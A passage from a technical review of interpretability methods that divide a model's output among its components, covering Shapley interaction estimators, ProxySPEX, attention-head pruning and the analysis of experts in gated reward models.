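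Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on a sentiment classifier and an image classifier with 14 input features each, and on artificial games with 30 players. SHAP-IQ was more accurate than sampling orders for the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices. For Faith-Shap, fitting the credits by weighted least squares was more accurate than SHAP-IQ on the sentiment classifier but less accurate on the artificial games. SHAP-IQ can estimate Faith-Shap credits only for the largest groups in an explanation, because no simple formula in terms of discrete derivatives is known for the smaller ones.

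### Fitting one credit per component

Shah and colleagues call their additive method for image classifiers COAR. In each ablation, they set the weights of a random 5 or 10% of the components to zero and measured the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They then estimated the credits for each image by ordinary linear regression.

| Classifier | Components | Share removed | Ablations per image | Average held-out correlation |
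|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |

For ResNet-50, leave-one-out effects reached a correlation of only 0.34. The ResNet-18 credits also predicted the effects of somewhat larger ablations, with a correlation of 0.70 when 12.5% of the components were removed and 0.68 when 15% were removed.

These are good results for such a simple model, but they leave much of the variance unexplained. Even with the best rescaling, a correlation of 0.74 corresponds to an R² of about 0.55, and 0.65 to about 0.42. Interactions probably account for part of the rest. Estimation error also contributes, since the ResNet-50 regression had only about four ablations per unknown credit.

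The credits were accurate enough to guide small edits. Shah and colleagues used them to choose eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 components whose removal would make the model worse at recognizing chain-link fences. Removing them cut accuracy on that class from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy.

### Interactions as Fourier coefficients

Adding a term for every pair or triple to such a regression soon becomes impractical. With 96 heads there are 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples. SPEX and ProxySPEX search for the few groups that matter, using the Fourier coefficients of the game:

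F(T) = (1 / 2^n) × Σ (−1)^(number of members of T in S) × v(S), summed over all coalitions S.

The Fourier coefficient F(T) measures how much the output depends on whether an even or odd number of the components in group T are in place. These coefficients determine every coalition's value, and each attribution index is a weighted sum of them. The Banzhaf value of component i is −2F(i), and the Banzhaf interaction of components i and j is 4F(i, j). The Shapley value of i is −2 times the sum of F(S) / |S| over all groups S that contain i and have an odd number of members.

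The variance of the output over all coalitions equals the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the empty group's. The share of that sum from single components is therefore the highest R² an additive explanation can reach. In both the AND game and the OR game, the two single-component coefficients are −1/4. The pair coefficient is +1/4 in the AND game and −1/4 in the OR game. All three coefficients have the same square, so an additive explanation can reach an R² of at most 2/3 in either game.

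*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses the ablations so that the measurements give sums of many coefficients. When a sum contains only one large coefficient, a second set of ablations reveals which group of features that coefficient belongs to, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. SPEX can handle about 1,000 input features and predicted language models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions. But it needs about 20,000 evaluations for 100 features and can fail if many coefficients are large.

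### ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues reduced the number of ablations needed by about a factor of ten by also assuming that when a group has a large interaction coefficient, smaller groups within it usually do too. They checked this on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, using SPEX fits with an R² above 0.9. When a group had one of the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one of its members did too.

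ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Draw random coalitions, with each component in place half the time, and measure their outputs.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the list of components in place. These are small decision trees added one after another, each reducing the error left by the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest, of which about 200 were enough in two tasks.
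4. Re-estimate these coefficients by regression on the original measurements if that improves cross-validated predictions.

The third step requires no more runs of the language model. *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025) shows that decision trees have exact Fourier forms and gives a formula for calculating Shapley values from them. At each split, the algorithm combines the coefficients of the two branches. Half their sum gives the coefficients for sets of components that exclude the splitting component, and half their difference (the branch where it is absent minus the branch where it is present) gives the coefficients for sets that include it.

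Suppose a tree for the OR game checks component 1 first. If component 1 is present, the tree outputs 1. Otherwise it checks component 2 and outputs 1 if that is present and 0 if not. The split on component 2 has coefficients of 1/2 for the empty group and −1/2 for component 2. Combining this branch with the constant 1 from the other branch gives the OR game's coefficients, which are 3/4 for the empty group and −1/4 each for component 1, component 2 and the pair.

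Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, an additive regression that pushes small credits to zero. They treated words, sentences or image patches as the players and tested both methods on 1,000 held-out coalitions per example. ProxySPEX's predictions were about 15 to 25% more faithful on average across four datasets. The gap grew as both methods received more measurements, which suggests that LASSO was limited by its lack of interaction terms, not just by a shortage of data.

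The estimate from the trees can be refined. Thies and colleagues fit a proxy model, extract its interactions, and then use the measured coalitions to estimate the interactions that the proxy missed. This works because the indices are linear, so the credit in the original game equals the credit in the proxy plus the credit in the game formed by the proxy's errors. Modelling interactions can help even when only the credit for each individual component is needed. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco) estimates Shapley values by fitting a polynomial with interaction terms instead of a linear function.

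Heidari, Li and Rabusseau compute credits on a proxy fitted to the original model. In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, they report speedups of 25 to 1,000 times over KernelSHAP-IQ at comparable accuracy. The credits match those from full enumeration of the proxy, but they are only as faithful to the original model as the proxy is.

### Interactions without smaller parts

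ProxySPEX can fail when an interaction has no lower-order parts. Suppose two heads each reverse the sign of a signal, so the reward model is right if both heads are in place or neither is, and wrong if only one is. Removing either head then has no effect on average across the other head's two states, so each head's own coefficient is zero and only the pair's is large. A decision tree chooses one split at a time, and neither head looks useful for the first split, so the tree may never find the pair.

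Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness with an artificial game made of ten random groups of five players. Each group had a Fourier coefficient, but the smaller groups inside it had none. Boosted trees predicted this game poorly, and LASSO cannot represent it. SPEX doesn't assume that interactions have smaller parts, so it is a better choice here if the analyst can run the evaluations it needs.

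By contrast, if a reward is an ordinary conjunction that requires five components together, all 32 Fourier coefficients have the same size, including those of the single components. Large conjunctions cause a different problem, because random coalitions rarely satisfy them. If ten components must all be in place, only about five of 5,000 random coalitions will contain all ten, so the trees have little to learn from.

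### Pruning attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, studying layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as separate groups of 96 heads. For each group, they measured accuracy on 120 high-school US history questions from MMLU for 5,000 random coalitions of heads. They removed heads by zeroing their outputs, then multiplied the layer's remaining outputs by its total number of heads divided by the number kept.

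The ProxySPEX and LASSO fits were each used to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning. A third method picked the best of 5,000 random sets of the required size. On the 111 held-out test questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were consistently the most accurate. This supports modelling interactions when removing many heads at once. However, the experiment covered only one model and one school subject, and with 111 questions the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is almost five percentage points.

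In the ProxySPEX fits, interactions accounted for a larger share of the variance in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. The removal rule may create some of these same-layer interactions. When one head is removed, the rule amplifies the other heads in that layer, so their effects depend on whether the removed head is present, even if the heads have unrelated functions. But the rule was the same in every layer, so it doesn't by itself explain why the interactions' share grew with depth.

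### Finding a few important heads

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an additive model for a narrower task, finding the five attention heads that a capability depends on most. Compressed sensing recovers a long list of numbers from few measurements when most of the numbers are close to zero. The paper assumes that few heads matter for a given task and that the effects of removing them roughly add up, and it treats interactions as noise.

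One study of Llama-3.1-8B ran 100 to 200 ablations, each removing 1 to 5% of the model's 1,024 attention heads, with each head removed about equally often. It then used LASSO to estimate each head's effect on accuracy. Removing the five top-ranked heads lowered accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems by 40.6 points on average, while scores on general language benchmarks fell by 1.0 point. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6%.

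They also compared their method with two direct searches. A one-round search removes each head alone and picks the five with the largest effects. A greedy search picks one head, keeps it removed, tests all the others again, and repeats until it has five.

| Task | Greedy search (5,120 evaluations) | One-round search (1,024) | Compressed sensing (100–200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
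| MBPP programming | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

The numbers are drops in task performance, so a higher number means the method found heads that matter more to the task. Compressed sensing did about as well as the one-round search on mathematics and programming, much better on swearing and worse on rhyming. It took more evaluations than listed, because Bair and colleagues tried several numbers of ablations and removal rates for each task and kept the best. Their recommended starting grid would take 1,800 evaluations in total, more than the one-round search.

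Greedy search did best on all four tasks. Unlike one-round search, it measures each head's effect after removing the heads already chosen, so interactions are one likely reason it did better, though repeated testing also reduces noise. When Bair and colleagues removed their five top mathematics heads in order, GSM8K accuracy fell by 28.1, 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points, which also suggests interactions. If the effects were additive and the ranking were correct, no drop would be larger than the one before it, so either the ranking was wrong or the heads interact.

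Bair and colleagues also compared their method with ProxySPEX and concluded that modelling interactions was unnecessary for their purpose. With 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads, their method found heads whose removal lowered the GSM8K score by 41.1 points. ProxySPEX, with 500 evaluations over the 96 heads in layers 14 to 16, found heads whose removal lowered it by 41.9 points.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks. ProxySPEX had 500 evaluations, which is probably too few to learn interactions. Butler and colleagues used 5,000 for a group of 96 heads. But ProxySPEX also had an easier search, because the two heads responsible for most of the GSM8K drop are in those three layers. The results also vary between runs. Elsewhere, Bair and colleagues report an average drop of 52.4 points for their own method with 300 evaluations.

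### Light and heavy damage

The three studies removed very different shares of their models' components. Shah and colleagues removed 5 or 10%, Bair and colleagues mostly 1 to 5%, and Butler and colleagues about half. The share matters because light ablations rarely remove both members of a given pair.

To see the size of the effect, suppose a model earns one unit of reward if heads 1 and 2 are both present, and another unit if at least one of heads 3 and 4 is. The table gives the best additive fit when each head is missing independently with the stated probability.

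| Chance that a head is missing | Credit for heads 1 and 2 | Credit for heads 3 and 4 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 each | 0.05 each | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.67 |

The model is the same in both rows. Light ablations almost never remove heads 1 and 2 together, so each appears to be worth nearly a full unit. Heads 3 and 4 appear almost useless because only one ablation in 400 removes both. The additive fit looks excellent because the coalitions where it is wrong are rare.

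COAR's success with light ablations is therefore consistent with ProxySPEX's advantage under heavy ones. The studies also used different models and outputs, so the removal rate may not be the only reason for the difference. An engineer who plans to remove a few heads can reasonably use an additive fit to light ablations, and will learn more from it than from Banzhaf values, which give all four heads in the example the same credit. If the plan is to remove half the heads, the engineer should measure coalitions of that size and allow for interactions.

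Light ablations are especially poor at finding backups. In the GSM8K experiment, Bair and colleagues used 100 ablations that each removed 2% of the heads, so the expected number that removed both heads in any given pair was 0.04. If two heads could replace each other, the method would almost certainly miss both.

Adding separate effects can also overestimate the joint damage when two groups of heads are both needed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports an experiment on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. The experiment replaced the outputs of five induction heads with their averages, then separately did the same for the rest of a larger community of heads, and then for the whole community. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effects of ablating the two groups separately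 added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole community.

### Rescaling the output instead

Some games are additive except that a nonlinear function is applied to the sum. *Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) introduces Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression, which learns an increasing function T from the coalition values without assuming a formula for it. T is chosen to undo the nonlinearity, so that T(v(S)) is approximately a sum of one credit for each member of S.

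The algorithm alternates between two steps. With the credits fixed, it sorts the coalitions by output and finds the non-decreasing T that best matches the sums of credits. Wherever the fitted values would decrease, it replaces the out-of-order neighbours with their weighted average. With T fixed, it adjusts the credits to reduce the squared error, keeps the s largest and sets the rest to zero. Both steps weight the coalitions as the Shapley fit does.

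In simulated games with three relevant players out of 20, the new method found all three at low and moderate noise and 65.3% of them at the highest noise level. A second test used a small prostate-cancer dataset and scored each subset of variables by the share of variance that a regression on that subset explained. Ordinary Shapley values gave the variable for seminal vesicle invasion over 10% of the total importance, while the new method gave it almost none. Standard variable-selection methods also dropped it.

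For a gated reward model under zeroing, the right T for the preference probability is known to be the log-odds transformation. The probability is σ of a sum of contribution contrasts, so its log-odds equal that sum exactly. Learning T could be useful when the function applied to the sum is unknown. However, the algorithm as published requires the value of every coalition, so it doesn't reduce the number of ablations and suits experts with stored scores better than attention heads.

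No increasing T can make a game additive if adding a component raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others. In the rescaled three-expert game, adding B to A lowers the margin, but adding B to C raises it. If T(v) were additive, adding B would move it in the same direction both times. The AND and OR games can't be made exactly additive either. In the AND game, each component alone leaves the output at 0, so both would need zero credit, but together they raise the output to 1.

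## What expert contributions show in trained gated reward models

A gated reward model with linear experts is the easiest case for attribution, because an analyst can compute every coalition's margin from stored scores. The credits' usefulness still depends on what the experts learned. If they all score responses alike, a developer learns very little from dividing the margin among them.

Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 papers by the same group, *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* and *Beyond Routing Weights*. Both train linear experts and a small router on top of a frozen reward model with three billion parameters.

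### Training the experts to differ

In the first paper, Wang and colleagues keep the architecture and data fixed and change only the training loss. Their "sparse" version adds three penalties, two of which use the entropy of the router's weights, H(π) = −Σ π_k log π_k. This entropy is 0 when one expert has all the weight and log K when all K experts have equal weight.

The local sparsity penalty is the average of H(π(x)) / log K over prompts. It falls when each prompt goes mainly to one expert. The global balance penalty is −H(π̄) / log K, where π̄ is the average of the weights over a training batch, so it falls when the batch as a whole uses all the experts. The diversity penalty is

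2 / [K(K − 1)] × Σ corr(Δ_i, Δ_j)², summed over all pairs of experts,

where Δ_k is expert k's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. It falls when the experts' judgments become uncorrelated.

The team trained models with five experts on Reddit questions and answers in four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. It did not give the models the category labels. After training, the team took the 50 validation prompts on which each expert had the most weight and labelled the expert with their most common category. An expert's purity is the share of its 50 highest-weighted test prompts that belong to its category. Its specialisation is its accuracy on its category minus the average accuracy of all five experts on that category.

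| Model | Accuracy | Routing entropy (0 to 1) | Correlation between experts | Purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 70.7% | – | – | – | – |
| Gated, no penalties | 72.9% | 0.996 | 0.594 | 60.8% | −0.4 |
| MiCRo | 72.6% | 1.000 | 0.525 | 50.3% | 0.2 |
| Sparse | 70.2% | 0.157 | 0.010 | 84.8% | 5.6 |

Without the penalties, the router gave every expert almost the same weight on every prompt, and the experts' outputs largely agreed. The purity of 60.8% is less impressive given that 41% of the test questions are academic.

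In a grid of single training runs, the penalties had separate effects. With sparsity but no balance, one expert received all the weight on every prompt. With sparsity and balance but no diversity, the router sent each prompt to one expert, but the experts' judgments had a correlation of 0.78 and their specialisation was close to zero. Another expert would usually have given the same verdict, so the routing weights alone don't show that a prompt depends on a particular expert. Purity can also mislead, since the highest value in the grid, 92%, came from a model that sent nearly everything to one expert.

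The sparse model was 2.7 points less accurate than the model without penalties and slightly less accurate than the single-score model. On 700K, a large mixed collection of preference pairs, accuracy with 20 experts was 1.0 point lower (83.8% against 84.8%). In the Reddit run that the team examined most closely, the loss came mainly from academic questions, where accuracy was 7.1 points below the single-score model's.

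Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to the router. The expert labelled "fiction" was also the most accurate of the five on academic and professional questions, but the router gave it only about a quarter of the weight there. An expert's label therefore describes the prompts it receives, which may not be the prompts it judges best.

### Changing the router's weights

The team then tested whether the experts' labels predict the effect of changing the weights. They used a dataset in which each pair of responses comes with two attributes, such as clarity and creativity, and the better response depends on which attribute counts. Only the training prompts specified the attribute. For each of 17 attributes, the team picked the expert, out of ten, whose highest-weighted examples most often involved that attribute. They set that expert's weight to w (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1) and rescaled the other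 weights to sum to 1 − w.

Of the pairs that the model got wrong with the target expert removed, the desired flip rate is the share it got right once the expert had weight w. This rate exceeded 60% for the sparse model at w = 1. Averaged over the four weights, it was 4.2 points higher than the best baseline's. The undesired flip rate, the share of correct answers that became wrong, stayed low.

The formula for the new margin helps to interpret these figures. If m_k is the target expert's own margin and m_rest is the rescaled margin of the others, then

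new margin = w m_k + (1 − w) m_rest.

On a pair that the other experts get wrong, m_rest is negative. The answer changes only if m_k is positive and w is large enough, and it cannot change back as w rises further. The formula therefore guarantees that the flip rate rises steadily with w in any gated model, though Wang and colleagues cite this rise as evidence that the intervention is predictable.

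At w = 1 the other experts have no weight, so the flip rate is the share of their mistakes that the target expert gets right by itself. An expert that guessed at random would correct half of those mistakes but also reverse half of the correct answers, so the low undesired flip rate is an essential part of the evidence. Even randomly chosen experts changed many preferences in the sparse model, because its experts differ so much. Choosing the expert by its routing pattern raised the desired flip rate further, and this increase is the best evidence that the labels are meaningful.

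### Adapting the router to new preferences

Distinct experts also make a model easier to adapt. The team took models trained on 700K, froze the experts, and updated only the router with 50 examples of each of seven attributes.

| Training data and backbone | Sparse: gain, final accuracy | No penalties: gain, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 700K, Llama 3B | 25.8 points, 72.1% | 9.6 points, 53.5% |
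| 700K, Qwen 8B | 36.1 points, 80.2% | 21.5 points, 65.9% |
| LMArena, Llama 3B | 21.8 points, 79.2% | 16.4 points, 78.7% |

A router with non-negative weights can only produce a margin between the lowest and highest of the experts' own margins, so it cannot reverse a preference that every expert shares. The larger gains therefore show that the sparse model's experts disagree in useful ways. But the advantage depends on the training data. After training on LMArena, a set of votes by chatbot users, the two models were almost equally accurate, and an ensemble of 20 reward models with adjustable weights did slightly better than either, at 80.0%.

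The experts that gained the most weight sometimes had surprising descriptions. For "innovativeness", the expert that gained the most weight was the one for questions with a factual error, a logical fallacy or an absurd premise. For "factual accuracy", it was the one for summarising or extracting information from a text, which makes sense.

### Choosing examples by contribution contrast

In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues interpret each expert through its contribution contrast instead of its routing weights. Their method, CoCo, takes the ten validation pairs on which an expert's contrast is largest in magnitude and uses a language model to describe what they have in common. It also applies the three penalties to the contrasts' magnitudes instead of the routing weights. With 20 experts on the Reddit data, the descriptions include "Blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured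 replies" and "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps".

Under zeroing, the contrasts are also the experts' exact Shapley values, so they add up to the full margin. But they don't directly show which experts, alone or together, determined the winner.

The paper has two measures based on which response is preferred. Expert-model agreement is the share of an expert's top-ranked pairs on which the expert and the full model prefer the same response. The removal flip rate is the share of those pairs on which removing the expert changes the model's preference. The paper averages both measures over experts and over several cut-offs, from the top 1% to the top 10% of pairs.

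CoCo was compared with the earlier sparse model, interpreted through its routing weights, and with two methods based on sparse autoencoders, SARM and WIMHF. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal state as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Fidelity measures how well a description of an expert or feature predicts where it is strong on new examples.

| Dataset and method | Model accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement | Removal flips |
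|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit: CoCo | 68.6% | 0.421 | 92.9% | 7.2% |
| Reddit: sparse, routing weights | 70.4% | 0.344 | 61.6% | 2.2% |
| Reddit: SARM | 62.7% | 0.162 | 68.3% | 1.4% |
| Reddit: WIMHF | 65.5% | 0.232 | 62.6% | 8.9% |
| 700K: CoCo | 83.6% | 0.357 | 97.4% | 1.3% |
| 700K: sparse, routing weights | 84.4% | 0.264 | 87.9% | 0.6% |
| 700K: SARM | 75.7% | 0.063 | 64.4% | 0.7% |
| 700K: WIMHF | 60.4% | 0.202 | 59.7% | 7.2% |

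For CoCo and the sparse model, these are averages over five random seeds. In the paper's more detailed comparisons on Reddit, CoCo has an agreement of 93.44% and a flip rate of 7.94%, presumably from a single run.

Five annotators also looked at the top ten examples for five experts or features per method. They rated CoCo highest for how coherent the examples were and how well the description fitted them. These ratings support using CoCo to describe experts, but they don't test whether the model's decisions depend on those experts.

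### One expert against the rest

In the winner game, agreement compares the full model with the expert alone, and the removal flip rate compares the full model with the coalition of all the other experts. Zeroing and rescaling produce the same winner when the weights are non-negative, so the choice between them doesn't affect either figure.

The full margin is the expert's contrast plus the total of the other contrasts, so at least one of these two amounts must favour the winner. That leaves three possibilities:

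1. Both favour the winner, so either the expert or the rest would have been enough.
2. Only the expert does. It outweighs the rest, and removing it changes the winner.
3. Only the rest do, and they outweigh the expert.

The flip rate is the share of pairs in case 2, and 100% minus the agreement is the share in case 3. The remaining pairs are in case 1. The table shows these shares for CoCo's more detailed Reddit results. The first three rows use the same trained model and differ only in how the team selected each expert's top pairs. The last two rows use models trained with different penalties, with pairs selected by contribution contrast.

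| Model and selection of pairs | Either is enough | Expert outweighs the rest | Rest outweigh the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo model, contribution contrast | 85.5% | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| CoCo model, score difference | 78.1% | 7.5% | 14.4% |
| CoCo model, routing weight | 69.6% | 8.3% | 22.1% |
| No penalties | 99.8% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Sparsity and diversity, no balance | 57.8% | 0.00% | 42.2% |

Agreement is highest for contribution contrast, but this is partly because the method selects pairs on which the expert has a large term, and a large term tends to dominate the sum. Removal flips test the expert's influence directly, and their rate hardly differs among the three ways of selecting pairs, though it is highest for routing weights.

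When the expert and the rest of the model disagree, the expert determines the winner in 55% of pairs selected by contribution contrast, compared with 34% of those selected by score difference and 27% of those selected by routing weights. Contribution contrast therefore finds some pairs that the expert decides, but on most of the pairs it selects, the model would make the same choice without the expert.

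### Why so few removals change the winner

The experts in the model without penalties are clearly redundant. On 99.8% of the selected pairs, one expert alone prefers the same response as the other 19 together, and Wang and colleagues report that the experts learned nearly identical reward directions. This is an OR game. If 20 identical experts have equal weights, each one's contribution contrast is 5% of the margin, but removing any one of them never changes which response wins.

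The model without the balance penalty has an equally low flip rate for a different reason. Its individual experts often disagree with the full model, but the other experts outweigh them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a single dominant expert. But removing that expert should still change some winners. If its flip rate were even 1%, the average over 20 experts would rise to 0.05%. The paper doesn't explain why the average is 0.00%.

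A low flip rate can also come from wide margins. If one response is clearly better, experts that measure very different qualities may all score it higher. CoCo's flip rate of 1.3% on 700K could have either cause. The model is more accurate there than on Reddit, so the pairs are probably easier, but its experts also overlap. On their own top pairs, they are only 1.7 points more accurate than the other experts, and three of the 20 have the same description, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints."

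The study can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't report flip rates by margin width, which would be a simple check. If the experts are identical, removing some of them doesn't change the winner even when the margin is narrow, because all the contrasts have the same sign. If the experts judge differently, a narrow margin usually means large contrasts nearly cancelled, as with +1.0 and −0.9, where removing the expert that contributed +1.0 changes the winner. If flips were rare even on narrow margins, redundancy would be the better explanation.

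Flip rates also vary with the number of experts, without a clear pattern. On Reddit, CoCo's flip rate was 6.6% with 5 experts, 0.1% with 10, 7.9% with 20, 0.5% with 30 and 3.1% with 50. The sparse model interpreted through routing weights reached 26.7% with 5 experts. A single flip rate is therefore weak evidence that one method finds more influential experts than another.

### What rescaling reveals about redundancy

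The contribution contrast of a redundant expert can be large even though the model doesn't need it. Removing the expert and rescaling the remaining weights gives a different measure. Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, derive the exact effect of this on the output of an expert layer in a language model. The algebra is the same for a margin. If M is the full margin, m_i is expert i's own margin and π_i its weight, removing expert i lowers the margin by

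[π_i / (1 − π_i)] × (m_i − M).

If an expert's own margin equals the model's margin M, its rescaled effect is zero whatever its weight, even though its contribution contrast is π_i M. The rescaled effect therefore shows how far the other experts fall short of replacing that expert.

The effect of removing a group A is the sum of π_i (m_i − M) over its members, divided by one minus their total weight. Song and Zheng point out that the effects of single removals therefore don't sum to the effect of removing the group. In the three-expert example from earlier sections, removing B raises the margin by 0.39 and removing C raises it by 0.98. Removing both raises it by 2.1, about one and a half times the sum of the separate increases.

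### How far results on language-model experts apply

Researchers have studied expert removal more thoroughly in language models, where single removals are also a poor guide. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested four statistics that engineers use to choose which experts to delete, including how often the router selects an expert and its average weight. None reliably predicted which removal would do more damage on a given token, in any of five layers of three models.

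Redundancy among experts is a likely reason. In the early and middle layers tested in OLMoE, removing seven of a layer's eight active experts raised the average prediction loss by less than 0.083, but in the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) likewise compared removing an expert associated with a concept, such as religion or clock times, with removing a matched control expert, and found no reliable drop specific to that concept. The model may compensate for one missing expert.

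Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied joint effects in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* by replacing experts in two language models singly, in pairs and in triples, and measuring the change in the model's preference between two answers. For each of 24 questions, they tried to identify the five combinations with the largest effects, out of 32, by adding up the measured single effects. This identified 69.2% of those combinations in one model and 76.7% in the other.

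Part of the difficulty is that replacing an expert changes the input to later layers, whose routers may then select different experts. When Xu and colleagues kept the later selections fixed, a prediction method based on derivatives became almost exact. A gated reward model has one router and no later expert layers, so its interactions come instead from the removal rule or from the step that turns a margin into a winner.

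### When the router also reads the response

The contribution contrast has a simple form because both responses get the same router weights. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, built a reward model for robots whose router reads the behaviour that the model is judging. The two recordings in a comparison can then have different weights, and expert k's term in the margin becomes

g_k(1) r_k(1) − g_k(0) r_k(0),

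where g_k and r_k are its weight and score, and 1 and 0 stand for the preferred and the other recording. The terms still add up to the margin, but an expert can now contribute without preferring either recording. If it scores both at 2 and has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it adds 0.8 to the margin. Adding a constant to all its scores would also change its contribution.

Rescaling also matters more, because after a removal it divides the rewards of the two recordings by different amounts. Zeroing and rescaling can therefore produce different winners, so an analyst would have to choose a removal rule before counting flips.

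### The missing test on pairs of experts

No published study appears to report an interaction index for the experts of a reward model. The closest is *CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a neural network to merge the internal states of three existing reward models. It computes exact Shapley values for each model's contribution to a response's reward by evaluating all eight coalitions of the models, replacing the signals of those left out with their training averages. Skywork usually has the largest share, though the other two models matter more on some responses.

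Zhang and colleagues then convert the Shapley values to shares of the total absolute credit. This hides the direction of each contribution, since credits of +3 and −2 become 60% and 40%. The merging network is non-linear, so the three models could well interact. The eight outputs are enough to calculate each pair's interaction, but Zhang and colleagues don't report these interactions.

In an example from finance, *Det-MASO* (2026) combines the forecasts of several trained agents in a weighted average. It rescales the weights for every coalition, measures how well the combined forecast correlates with later returns, and computes exact Shapley interaction indices.

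An analyst could run a similar test on Wang and colleagues' models with the scores they already produce. For each preference pair, the analyst would remove each expert alone and each pair of experts, which takes 20 + 190 = 210 small calculations, and record an output of 1 if the full model's winner still wins and 0 if it doesn't. The interaction between two experts near the full model is then the discrete derivative of this output for those two experts, with all the others in place.

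Suppose four experts have contrasts of 0.5, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.1. In a second case, the third expert's contrast is −0.6 instead. The table shows what happens when the analyst removes the first two experts.

| Third contrast | Full margin | Without the first | Without the first two | Interaction near the full model | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |
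| −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 | +1 | 0 |

In the first case, the two experts can each substitute for the other, so removing one at a time does not reveal their importance. In the second, the model needs both. Their contribution contrasts are 0.5 in both cases. The Shapley interaction index is 0 in the second case because it also averages over coalitions without the third expert, where either of the two is enough. A developer who wants to know what the trained model depends on should therefore also report the interaction near the full model.

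Finding the smallest group of experts whose removal changes the winner doesn't require a search, because the margin is additive under zeroing. The group consists of the experts with the largest contrasts in the winner's favour, taken in order until their total exceeds the margin. If no such group exists, every expert either favours the winner or is neutral.

The three experts with the same description on 700K would be a natural place to start. If they are substitutes for one another, removing all three together should change many more winners than the total changed by removing each one separately.

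## Attention heads and layers inside a reward network

Removing a linear expert from a gated reward model leaves the other experts' inputs unchanged, whereas the layers of the underlying language model depend on each other because each one works on the output of the layers before it.

### Dividing a reward among layers

Almost all current reward models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and its layers add to this list one after another. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. If the model has L layers, the stream at the last token ends up as

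h = e + Σ (a_l + m_l), summed over l = 0, …, L − 1,

where e is the token's embedding and a_l and m_l are the outputs of layer l's attention part and MLP. The reward head is linear, with a weight vector w and a constant b, so r = w·h + b. Substituting the sum for h gives

r = b + w·e + Σ (w·a_l + w·m_l).

Each term is the contribution of one component. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses this formula as the basis of a software library for studying reward models. The margin of a preference pair can be divided in the same way, by subtracting each component's contribution to the rejected response's reward from its contribution to the chosen one's. An attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so its contribution can be divided further among single heads.

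In real models, a normalisation before the reward head divides the stream by a measure of its size, S, and multiplies each number by a learned factor. The output is then linear in the layers' outputs only if S stays at its value from the intact run, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out for language models in *The Hydra Effect*. Nadaf describes a test in which the contributions add up to the model's reward to floating-point precision, but also states that the library's projections leave out the normalisation. These statements can't both be true of a model if the normalisation changes the stream.

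### Why removal gives a different answer

A component's contribution is what it added directly to the reward. It equals the drop in reward from deleting the component's output at the last token while holding S and all later components at their original values. McGrath and colleagues call this the direct effect. Ordinary removal lets the later components change in response, which gives the total effect, equal to the leave-one-out effect.

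Suppose an early layer detects a false claim and writes a signal in a direction orthogonal to w. A late layer turns this signal into a penalty of −3. The layers' contributions are 0 and −3, which correctly sum to the total effect of −3. But removing either layer raises the reward by 3, so an analyst who used contributions to predict the effect of removing each layer would miss the early layer.

In experiments on language models, *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) found that the contributions of attention heads were uncorrelated with the exact effects of removing them. The paper also tested a gradient-based estimate. The 20 heads it ranked highest had 48% of the effect of the true top 20 when the estimate ignored paths through later attention layers, and 92% when it included them.

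In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) scored how strongly each component feeds later ones, then cut these connections in language models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the scores and the resulting damage was 0.72 to 0.96. Measurements from a single run can therefore predict the damage from a removal well if they include the connections it breaks.

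### The test on two reward models

Nadaf compared contributions with activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. Nadaf ran each model on the chosen response, inserted one component's output from the rejected response, and measured the change in reward. In game-theoretic terms, this is a leave-one-out effect in which removing a component means replacing its output with the one from the rejected response.

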